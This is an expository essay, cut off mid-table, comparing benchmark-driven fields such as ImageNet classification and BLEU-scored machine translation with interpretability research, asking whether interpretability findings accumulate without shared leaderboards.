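# Benchmark-driven fields of machine learning as a yardstick for cumulative progress in interpretability

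## What is being compared: benchmarks, interpretability and cumulative progress

Researchers in several branches of machine learning, such as image classification and machine translation, test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with shared data and a scoring rule. Public leaderboards rank the results, so anyone can check whether a new method beats the last one. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, has no common leaderboard of this kind, and people in the field often cite this as a reason why its findings accumulate less.

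Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability lacks a "forcing function" that mainstream machine learning has, the requirement that a new method show gains on established benchmarks. (A forcing function is a constraint that makes people do what they might otherwise skip.) In their account of the incentives, reviewers can accept an interpretability paper for its novelty alone and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering, whereas an applied researcher gets a benchmark score immediately. They add that the mainstream field matured by moving from toy problems such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to more realistic ones such as the photographs of ImageNet.

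The position paper proposes that researchers judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. It asserts the contrast between interpretability and benchmark-driven fields in a few sentences and does not measure how much progress either has accumulated. Whether the contrast holds depends on what benchmarks did for the fields that have them and on what "accumulate" means.

### The common task framework

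Mark Liberman, a computational linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, named the arrangement behind these scoreboards the "common task". An organiser collects examples with their correct answers and splits them in two. Every team receives the first part, the training data, and the organiser keeps the second part hidden. Each team builds a system from the training data and gives it to a referee, who runs it on the hidden part, scores it by a rule that everyone knew beforehand, and publishes the scores in order. Nobody has to judge whether a system is elegant or its theory plausible, and teams cannot memorise the test answers because they do not have them.

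Speech recognition shows what a scoring rule looks like. As Sebastian Ruder recounts in his 2021 essay *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, researchers there first counted the percentage of words a system got right and later settled on the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

A system that mishears one word of a ten-word sentence and drops another scores 2/10, or 20%. The rule treats all words as equally important, so losing "the" counts as much as losing "not". Ruder relays Liberman's argument that, for research that will take decades, a crude score that is easy to compute is good enough if it points in the general direction of the distant goal. A technology needs a measure fitted to the errors that matter to its users only when it comes close to use.

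Such a score is a proxy metric, an easily computed number that stands in for the quality of interest. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures that quality, and this can be very low. Systems passed human performance on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, within about a year of its release, although Ruder still considered general question answering far from solved at the time.

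The framework grew out of a loss of trust. Liberman traces this to the 1960s, when John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed machine translation research for the US government and thought little of it. Pierce saw "glamour and deceit" there and in speech recognition. In his view, attractive theories drew in money, and neither the researchers nor their sponsors could tell whether anything worked. His verdict nearly ended American work on machine translation for decades. Funding for speech and language research returned in 1986, when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed to protect the sponsor by giving every project a well-defined, objective evaluation. NIST, the US standards institute, prepared the hidden data and refereed the evaluations, first for speech and then for translation and many other tasks.

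The framework began as a safeguard for funders, who could use it to check whether a system worked. They left the question of why it worked to the researchers.

*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) describes the contests of the mid-1980s as narrower than the data challenges that came before them. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, recalls that his colleagues had long set one another such challenges, including one in 1983 with a dataset he had gathered by hand. An entry could be an understanding of what was in the data or an interesting way of looking at it, so a good explanation could have been an entry. The mid-1980s contests instead used a predefined metric to determine the winner automatically.

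The narrowing led to steady progress. In Liberman's summary, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. At a hypothetical 10% a year, an error rate of 40% would fall to about 14% in a decade. Most of the steps are small, and a change of 1% can be cause for celebration.

Donoho argues that rapid progress needs shared data, shared code and a challenge together, and he describes what happens when one is missing. Without shared data, groups report results that nobody can compare. Without shared code, competitors learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. Some of the DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret, as did the million-dollar Netflix contest to predict which films customers would like. Without a challenge, researchers have no defined task, so they explore the data and report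 what they see. Interpretability, which Donoho does not discuss, often looks like this last case, with open models and open code but no agreed problem for everyone to work on.

He goes further and credits these practices, more than deep learning itself, with the speed of recent progress in AI. That claim is harder to accept as it stands. His evidence is largely his own long experience of the fields concerned, and he also offers a rival explanation, the growth in computing power. He estimates that the world's computing budget is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when the smartphone era began. Because these fields had both benchmarks and vastly more computing power, we can learn little from them about what benchmarks would have done alone.

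### What interpretability researchers do

Entrants in a common task try to build a system that gives right answers, while interpretability researchers study what happens inside an existing system when it gives right or wrong ones. As a network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and most interpretability methods either read or change them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the mechanistic branch of the field, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour. Four kinds of method from the survey recur throughout the comparison with other fields.

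A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record a language model's activations at every word of a thousand sentences, label each word by its class, such as noun or verb, and train the classifier on most of the examples. If the classifier then labels the remaining words correctly, the activations contain information about word class, but the model's later layers may not use it.

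A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. If a feature is active on passages about borzois (Russian hounds) and inactive elsewhere, a researcher will label it a "borzoi detector". Training finds the feature, but a person chooses the label, which Barez and colleagues warn may be subjective.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out one behaviour. In the standard example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this to two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. The first kind copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. The second kind, called an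 induction head, works at the final B. It searches back for a position that holds information about a preceding B, finds C, and makes the model more likely to predict C as the next token. When researchers disabled the induction heads, the model got worse at using patterns in its context. This result is evidence that the heads play a causal role, and a probe alone cannot provide such evidence.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. To make a model less flattering, researchers can average its activations over flattering answers and over plain ones, subtract the plain average from the flattering one, and then subtract the result from the model's activations during new conversations. The intervention has worked if the flattery drops and the answers otherwise stay sensible, though researchers may still not know how the model produces flattery.

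### Three senses of cumulative progress

Cumulative progress in a benchmark-driven field can mean at least three things. The first is score progress, a rise over time in the best score on a fixed test. The second is additive gains, improvements that still help when added to the strongest existing system. The third is retained results, findings that later work keeps and relies on.

An invented field shows how these can differ. Suppose several teams build software to identify birds from sound recordings and test it every year on the same thousand hidden clips.

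| Year | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team A's system | 40% |
| 2 | Team A's system with team B's wind filter | 34% |
| 3 | Team C's new design, built from scratch | 25% |
| 3 | Team C's design with team B's wind filter | 25% |
| 4 | Team D's new design, again from scratch | 20% |

The field retains very little of its earlier work, even though the error rate halves in four years and a graph of it looks like steady accumulation. Adding the wind filter lowers the error rate in year 2 but not in year 3, because team C's design already handles wind. By year 4 the winning system contains nothing that teams A, B and C built, and if team D keeps its code secret, nobody can say what made the difference.

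Suppose someone on team B listens to the clips the software got wrong and notices that one species of warbler sings a different song when a rival is near. Biologists confirm this, and ten years later they still rely on it when they plan field recordings. The result has been retained, even though it never improved any score in the table.

Additive gains bring score progress with them, because a gain that improves the strongest system also sets a new best score on the same test. Scores can also improve without additive gains, as they did when team C started over. Retention can occur with either kind of progress or with neither.

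This matters for the claim about the forcing function, because requiring gains on a benchmark most directly affects score progress. Even then, the requirement promotes score progress only if the baseline, meaning the existing or simple method that a newcomer must beat, is strong. A team that entered in year 4 with a system at 30% could truthfully report a gain over team A without improving the field's best score.

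The requirement does not oblige anyone to keep a finding. Donoho is very enthusiastic about challenges, but he says that competitions do not inevitably produce lasting results or knowledge. When the leading entries score close together, a set of arbitrary tweaks can win by luck. In his account, the community picks out the advances worth passing on by critically reviewing the open code.

Interpretability has retained some results without a leaderboard. The induction circuit dates from 2021, and Barez and colleagues still use it as a running case study five years later. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 account of certain layers in language models as a kind of key-value memory, where a pattern in the input calls up stored content. This account led later researchers towards methods for editing the facts a model has stored. Orgad and colleagues also point to a citation analysis which found that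 interpretability papers have mostly conceptual influence. Other researchers cite the work but seldom credit it with changing how they train, design or evaluate models. A few well-chosen examples show that findings can last without a leaderboard, but not that the field as a whole retains its findings well.

### Many metrics, little agreement

Barez and colleagues report that interpretability still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. They consider these necessary for it to become a "cumulative scientific discipline". Orgad and colleagues take a similar view, but Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

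Researchers score SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct the activations and how few features they need to do it. They score circuits by how much of a behaviour the circuit reproduces, and steering by how much the behaviour changes. But all three can be used to steer a model. Suppose three groups want to reduce flattery. One reports that its SAE reconstructs 95% of the variation in the activations, another that its circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour, and the third that its edit cut flattering answers by half. Even if all three numbers are correct, a reader can't tell from them which method to use.

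Nobody could call this a shortage of metrics. Barez and colleagues themselves set out five dimensions of a good explanation, from causal validity to whether people can understand it, and offer three example metrics for each. Even two metrics from the same dimension can point in different directions. Necessity is the share of a model's performance that disappears when one knocks out the circuit; sufficiency is the share that remains when one knocks out everything else:

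necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / full performance)

sufficiency = performance with the circuit alone / full performance

Suppose a model scores 80 on a task, 60 without the circuit and 72 with the circuit alone. Necessity is then 0.25 and sufficiency is 0.9. The circuit alone achieves nearly the full score, but the model also keeps most of its score without the circuit, perhaps because other components do the same work. Whether this is a good circuit depends on whether one wants to know what can produce the behaviour or what must be removed to stop it. The figures also depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the knocked-out activations, and there are several common choices.

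Interpretability also has shared benchmarks, such as MIB, which uses standard tasks to test methods for locating circuits and causal variables. Researchers have not agreed on which of these tests a new method must pass. Barez and colleagues call their framework a starting point and concede that its metrics are not uniquely correct and its thresholds may be arbitrary.

They also leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method under test. The referee in a common task needs such an answer. A careful listener can provide one for a speech recording by writing down the words, but nobody has one for most behaviours of a large language model. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest building some of the tests from small artificial models whose mechanisms are known in advance.

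## Image classification on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of web photographs with ground-truth labels that people supplied by naming what each photograph shows. Its history is the strongest case for the view that a benchmark makes a field's progress cumulative.

In the standard ImageNet task, a system has to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, among them birds, musical instruments and a great many breeds of dog. It learns from about 1.28 million labelled images, and researchers usually test it on another 50,000, the validation set. For each image the system ranks the classes from most to least likely, and two measures count its errors:

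top-1 error = images whose labelled class does not come first / all images

top-5 error = images whose labelled class does not come in the first five / all images

Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate. If a photograph of a spaniel on a sofa is labelled "sofa", and a system ranks "spaniel" first and "sofa" third, its answer counts as wrong under the top-1 measure but correct under top-5. The top-5 measure suits pictures that contain several things, since each picture has only one label.

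Researchers competed on the task every year from 2010 to 2017. Neural networks became popular again after AlexNet won in 2012, and scores then rose fast. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report a best top-5 accuracy of 89% in the 2013 challenge and 93% in 2014. The best model of 2018 reached 96% on the validation set. Although the challenge used different images from the validation set, the error evidently fell from about 11% to about 4% in five years.

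### A second test set

The common task framework depended on hidden test data, but ImageNet's validation labels were public, and most papers reported results for models developed and tested on the same 50,000 images. A researcher who tries a hundred variants and publishes the best one may only have found the variant that suits those images, and over a decade a whole field could fool itself this way. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The method worked even though practitioners put the test data online, against the statistical rule that test data should stay hidden.

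To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht and colleagues built a new version of the test set. They collected photographs from around the same period on Flickr, the original source. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to select every image that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. For each class, they drew ten new images with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the originals, and they removed mistakes by hand. Nobody could have tuned an existing model on the resulting 10,000 images.

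Every model did worse on them, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

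The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which cancels about five years of progress. Yet the order hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scores 70% on the original images gets about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% gets about 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they had more years of tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points.

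### Why the order holds when the scores do not

The drop probably comes from the choice of images. Recht and colleagues assembled two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. Average top-1 accuracy was 2.1 points above the original level on the images that workers had selected most often, and 3.2 points below it on images with a selection frequency of at least 70%. On the set with matched frequencies, it was 11.8 points below. They had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. This seemingly minor choice of photographs therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest of the later networks they tested, so an accuracy of 72% is hard to interpret unless one knows how the images were chosen.

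Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the order could survive such changes, though they do not claim that it is the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty and every system has a skill. The further the skill exceeds the difficulty, the likelier a correct answer. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Take a variance of 3 and two systems with skills of 1 and 2. On a test with mean difficulty 0 they score 69% and 84%. On a harder test with mean difficulty 1 they score 50% and 69%. Both scores fall, but the better system stays ahead and loses less, as in the experiment.

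The order holds in this model because a single number describes each system, so no system can be good at one kind of image and bad at another. The ImageNet classifiers may have come close to this. They trained on the same images, and Recht and colleagues noticed that the networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images. The way researchers used the test set may also have helped preserve the order. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had argued that a test set can stay reliable through a great many trials if researchers learn little from each one beyond whether the new model beat the best score so far.

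Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, discusses the standard complaints about gaming and overfitting and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. In an article about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he answers that model rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Rankings carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, although accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar.

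His most extreme example is a dataset he helped create. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. The researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. Designs that learn better from ImageNet evidently also learn better from a quite different dataset.

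### Where the gains came from

A stable ranking tells us that the newer models were better, but it doesn't tell us what made them so. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, split the gains among computing power ("compute"), training images and better algorithms, a category that includes network designs. They fitted this equation to published ImageNet results:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

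C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

D = constant + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(number of training images)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, unlimited compute cannot make up for a shortage of images, or the reverse. Nobody can measure the quality of algorithms directly, so the equation uses the calendar year as a proxy. If a model from 2017 outperforms one from 2012 that had the same compute and images, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

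The shares still depend on the order of the changes. Suppose an old model gains 10 points from more compute and then 14 from better algorithms, while in the reverse order it gains 18 from algorithms and then 6 from compute. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, a method called Shapley values. In this example, algorithms get 16 of the 24 points and compute gets 8.

| Step | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
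|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

BiT-L and ViT-e are later models that used far more compute and more images. Algorithms and compute contributed about equally overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute in the later ones. Growth in computing power, Donoho's rival explanation for recent progress, thus accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the gains in these comparisons. Much of the progress can therefore be credited to the researchers who competed on the benchmark, though the split doesn't show how much they would have achieved without it.

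The shares are rough. The error reductions that accompany them do not add up: 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, but only 27.6 from AlexNet to ViT-e. Some algorithms also help only at scale. Andrej Karpathy found that a miniature vision transformer, a modern design, did poorly when he limited it to the compute of a network from 1989. Dividing the credit in such cases is somewhat artificial.

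Erdil and Besiroglu also measure algorithmic progress by the compute required for a given accuracy, which they estimate halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier estimated 16 months, using AlexNet's accuracy as the target. The halving time depends heavily on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%, which old methods could hardly reach with any amount of compute.

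The equation's algorithms include the training recipe, meaning how one presents the images to a network and adjusts it in response. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) isolated the recipe's effect by changing only the recipe for ResNet-50, a 2015 design that many papers still used as a baseline. Top-1 accuracy rose from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4% with theirs, without any extra images.

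Most of the techniques in the new recipe came from other people's papers. Among many other changes, it blends two photographs and trains the network to recognise both, distorts images at random, and skips some layers during training. It also makes 600 passes through the training images where the original made 90, so some of the gain comes from extra compute. The paper's least compute-intensive recipe removes most of the doubt about whether the other changes helped. It still reaches 78.1% with 100 passes over smaller images, 160 pixels square instead of 224, which means it processes a little over half as many pixels as the original did.

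This gain is too large to be luck. When Wightman and colleagues repeated one of their recipes with 100 random seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 0.1 points. Their best network scored 68.7% on the new test set from Recht and colleagues, close to the 69.0% predicted by the straight line from 2019. The better recipe therefore does not seem to have exploited quirks of the original validation images.

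This example shows that a leaderboard may not rank designs reliably, because accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Before 2021, papers reported accuracies for ResNet-50 ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%. A new design at 79% would have looked almost four points better than the original ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 could reach 80.4% with its new recipe. That is also higher than the 78.3% that Recht and colleagues recorded for ResNet-152, a network three times as deep, but ResNet-152 reaches 82.4% with a modern recipe. Using the same recipe for every design does not fully solve the problem, because a recipe can suit one design better than another.

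The result is more encouraging for cumulative progress. Wightman and colleagues combined tricks that researchers had published for other networks. The tricks still helped, and the combination beat the best earlier ResNet-50 by almost a percentage point. These gains are additive, but only within one design, since ResNet-50 was by then far from the strongest system on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is also a retained result, because researchers were still comparing new designs with it six years after it was invented.

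### What an ImageNet score measures

All these scores are measured against ImageNet's labels, some of which are wrong or incomplete. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports new human labels for the validation images and existing models' scores on them. For the less accurate half of the models, accuracy on the new labels rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. The relationship was weaker among the better models, several of which matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. For those models, an "error" may be a better answer than the official label, and a further gain on the original labels may only show that the model has learned the original labellers' habits.

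The evidence that progress on ImageNet carries over to other datasets is mixed. Recht and colleagues cite work by Simon Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet models on other image collections and found that the models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better there too. On some other datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy brings no consistent improvement, and for certain tasks more varied training images help where a newer design does not. *LOVM* (2023) reports a further exception for models that connect images with text. The order of these models changes from one dataset to the next, so no single score, including ImageNet accuracy, describes them well.

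In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that ImageNet lacks the construct validity to support claims of progress towards general-purpose vision, or even general AI. Others had treated rising scores as such progress, and ImageNet's creators had hoped to cover the whole world of objects. But the creators took the classes almost wholesale from WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had made for another purpose. The classes range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and no theory of what seeing involves guided the choice.

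The photographs are just as particular, and objects tend to sit in the centre of the frame. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. If the creators had searched in Hindi, they would have collected very different pictures of weddings and even of spices. Raji and colleagues do not think a bigger dataset would fix this. They want benchmarks used for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as error analysis, used for anything broader.

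One can reply that the rankings transfer. If the same designs win on ImageNot, the peculiarities of ImageNet's classes don't explain why they won. I find no good answer to this from those who think the field merely chased one dataset's quirks.

The stable ranking is a much weaker answer to Raji and colleagues' criticism. It shows that one design sorts photographs into classes better than another, but not how close either is to general vision. The ranking could also be stable even if every model did badly on pictures from India.

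Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate these claims using tools from psychological testing. An ImageNet score supports a claim about new images from the same source if the test images are numerous, come from one distribution and are independent of the models. A claim about other image-classification problems needs evidence that the result extrapolates to them. A claim of progress on image classification in general also needs an argument that the benchmark captures that concept. The second test set provides evidence on the claim about new images, and ImageNot on the claim about other problems. In the version a philosophy journal accepted in August 2026, Freiesleben and Zezulka still hold that ImageNet results can support conclusions about research progress, provided that researchers state and check these conditions.

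### After the ImageNet era

Researchers could once follow the best ImageNet scores on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and kept leaderboards for each task. Meta, its owner, shut it down in July 2025. According to Coursera, the data remain public. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) adds that the leaderboards are gone and the old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Codesota presents itself as the site's successor, so it has a stake in this account. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has written that he is reviving the site with AI agents that read papers and compile the leaderboards, and that he checks the results for now.

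By then the field's attention had long since moved to language models. Hardt dates the end of the ImageNet era to the success of the transformer, a network design that researchers could scale up easily and train on text without human labels. He doubts that model rankings are still as stable as they were on ImageNet. Researchers there all trained their models on the same images, but nobody outside a company knows how much material resembling the test was in its language model's training data, so a worse model may score higher because it was trained on more of that material. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. Many newer benchmarks also combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders.

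## Machine translation and the BLEU score

A sentence has many good translations, so a computer can't grade a translation by looking up the right answer, as it can for a photograph in ImageNet, which has one official label. Since 2002 most researchers in machine translation have relied on BLEU, a score for how closely a system's wording matches a human translator's. Critics were publishing accounts of its limitations by 2006.

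Machine translation progressed all the same. In the 2025 human evaluation at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat professional translators (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). It is less clear how much BLEU contributed to this, because Gemini is a general-purpose language model and nearly all the competing teams built on language models too.

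### Scoring a sentence by hand

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It compares a system's output with a reference, a translation by a person, and counts the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and BLEU uses runs of one to four:

pₙ = n-grams in the output that match the reference / all n-grams in the output

brevity penalty = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

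BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference. The fractions pₙ are called modified precisions because an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without that limit, the output "the the the the" would have a perfect p₁ against any reference that contains "the". The brevity penalty stops a system from scoring well by outputting only the few words most likely to match.

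Suppose the reference is "the minister will not meet the union leaders on Friday", and two systems produce these outputs:

- Output A: "the minister will meet the union leaders on Friday"
- Output B: "the minister will not see the heads of the union on Friday"

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 9/9 | 8/12 |
| Two-word runs (p₂) | 7/8 | 5/11 |
| Three-word runs (p₃) | 5/7 | 2/10 |
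| Four-word runs (p₄) | 3/6 | 1/9 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.895 | 1 |
| BLEU | 66.9 | 28.6 |

For output A, the product of the four precisions is 0.3125, and its fourth root is 0.748. The output has nine words and the reference has ten, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. Multiplying 0.748 by the penalty gives a score of 66.9 on a 100-point scale. Output B contains "the" three times and the reference only twice, so one "the" is unmatched, along with "see", "heads" and "of".

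Output A means the opposite of the reference, yet it scores more than twice as high as output B, which is an accurate translation. In practice, BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions, so much of this noise averages out, but a system that consistently words things differently from the reference translator will still lose points.

### What 769 papers did with the score

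*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences, published from 2010 to 2020, that compared at least two translation systems. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. That second share reached 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics as alternatives to BLEU in the same decade, with evidence that they agreed better with human judgement. Apart from the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the surveyed conferences, and only two appeared in more than two papers. One of the two was chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words.

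Marie and colleagues suppose that researchers kept using BLEU so their results could be compared with earlier work, and because everyone felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Reviewers also asked for it. One reviewer at a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric but not BLEU. Machine translation had the forcing function that Orgad and colleagues find missing in interpretability, and it kept an old metric in use long after people had built better ones.

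Scores from different papers were less comparable than they seemed. Before 2015, few papers copied scores from earlier publications to compare with their own, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% did. In those two years, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better even though the systems they compared had used different data. Statistical significance tests, which check whether a difference could be due to chance, appeared in 65% of papers in 2011, the peak year, but their use fell sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had all five faults: they used only BLEU, copied scores, used no standard scoring tool, ran no significance test and compared systems that had used different data. Baselines did grow stronger over the decade, unlike those in document retrieval.

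### How far a BLEU difference can mislead

To show the effects these habits can have, Marie and colleagues rescored systems from the 2020 round of WMT. In Japanese to English, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU and a system from Tohoku University and its partners scored 25.5. Most papers would have treated this 1.1-point lead as a clear win, and it was statistically significant. Under chrF the order was reversed, with 0.536 for Tohoku and 0.535 for NiuTrans, though the difference was not significant. Human judges ranked Tohoku first. In Chinese to English, the system the judges liked best ranked fourth on BLEU.

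In a second demonstration, they replaced the last sentence of Tohoku's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so the thousands of unmatched words inflated the denominator of every precision. When they replaced the sentence with an empty line instead, the score did not change.

The test found no significant difference between the damaged output and the original. It resamples the test sentences at random, with replacement, to create many new test sets, and compares the two outputs on each. About 37% of these sets omit the altered sentence, so the outputs are identical on them. The size of a BLEU difference therefore does not show whether it is reliable, yet researchers who skipped the test mostly relied on size.

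The third example bears directly on copied scores. A BLEU score depends on how one splits the text into words and whether one keeps capital letters, and papers often did not report these choices.

| Processing of output and reference | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 0.536 |
| All lower case | 26.9 | 0.549 |
| Split into tokens | 26.7 | 0.541 |
| Split, with standardised punctuation | 26.8 | 0.541 |
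| The same, with more aggressive splitting | 27.8 | 0.541 |

All five rows describe the same translations. The difference between 25.5 and 27.8 is twice NiuTrans's lead, and a researcher who compared a score from the last row with one copied from the first would report an improvement that did not exist. The SacreBLEU tool has standardised the processing since 2018, but many papers that copied scores still did not use it in 2020.

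Data preparation also affects BLEU scores. Researchers often discard very long sentences from the training data and seldom mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the length limit from 120 tokens to 60, an English–German system's score dropped from 30.9 BLEU to 26.6. Researchers who change their method and their data together can't attribute a gain to either, so much of this literature is poor evidence that gains are additive, even where the methods worked. Marie and colleagues still consider BLEU a valid metric when researchers use it properly.

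### Testing the metric against people

The field could tolerate all this in individual papers partly because it had a better check in WMT, which has run since 2006. Each year, the organisers collect new texts, commission professional translations of them, and invite teams to submit their systems' translations. People then judge the submissions, and the official ranking is based on their judgements.

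WMT also runs a second competition, in which the entrants are metrics. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain how it works. Expert annotators mark the errors in each system's translations, which yields a human ranking. Each metric then scores the same translations, and the organisers measure how well its ranking agrees with the human one. A simple measure is pairwise accuracy:

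pairwise accuracy = pairs of systems that the metric puts in the human order / all pairs of systems

On the Japanese–English pair from 2020, chrF gets the top two systems right but BLEU does not. Since 2024 the official measure has been a softer version that also accounts for the confidence in each ranking. If the human scores give little confidence about which of two systems is better, a metric loses little by preferring the wrong one.

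The most useful practice that interpretability could borrow from machine translation is studying the metrics themselves. Researchers proposed rival metrics and tested them every year. They also had a check that did not depend on any metric, because people who read both languages can tell whether a translation is good. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that a network relied on, also have metrics that disagree, but it is much harder to say who could settle the disagreement.

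The yearly tests did change the organisers' minds. They titled their report on the 2022 metrics *Stop Using BLEU*, and the subtitle recommended neural metrics, which are networks trained to predict human scores. Even chrF, the better choice in 2021, is no longer preferred. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, grouped its variant chrF++ with BLEU as a surface-level metric that agrees poorly with human judgement. They used chrF++ only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, languages for which nobody had established that the newer metrics work.

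### Where the automatic and human rankings parted

By 2025 the systems were so good that ordinary texts no longer distinguished between them well. The WMT25 organisers, whose findings are subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, used a model to predict from the source text alone how hard a passage would be to translate, then kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. They also chose recent material, such as news from February 2025, to limit overlap with the systems' training data. This partly addresses Hardt's worry that companies may have trained their language models on material resembling the test.

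With 36 teams and 24 further systems to rank, the organisers could not afford to have people judge everything. They first combined several automatic scores. For most languages there were five: two language models acting as judges, two neural metrics that use a reference, and one that uses only the source and the output. They rescaled the average so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a number equal to the count of systems. People then judged about 18 systems per language pair, marking each error and giving every passage a score from 0 to 100. (For two pairs, annotators classified the errors and a formula computed the score.)

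A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic scale in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The human judges disagreed, sometimes drastically.

| English into | Shy: human score | Shy: human rank | Best system according to people | Its human score | Its automatic score (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 6.7 |
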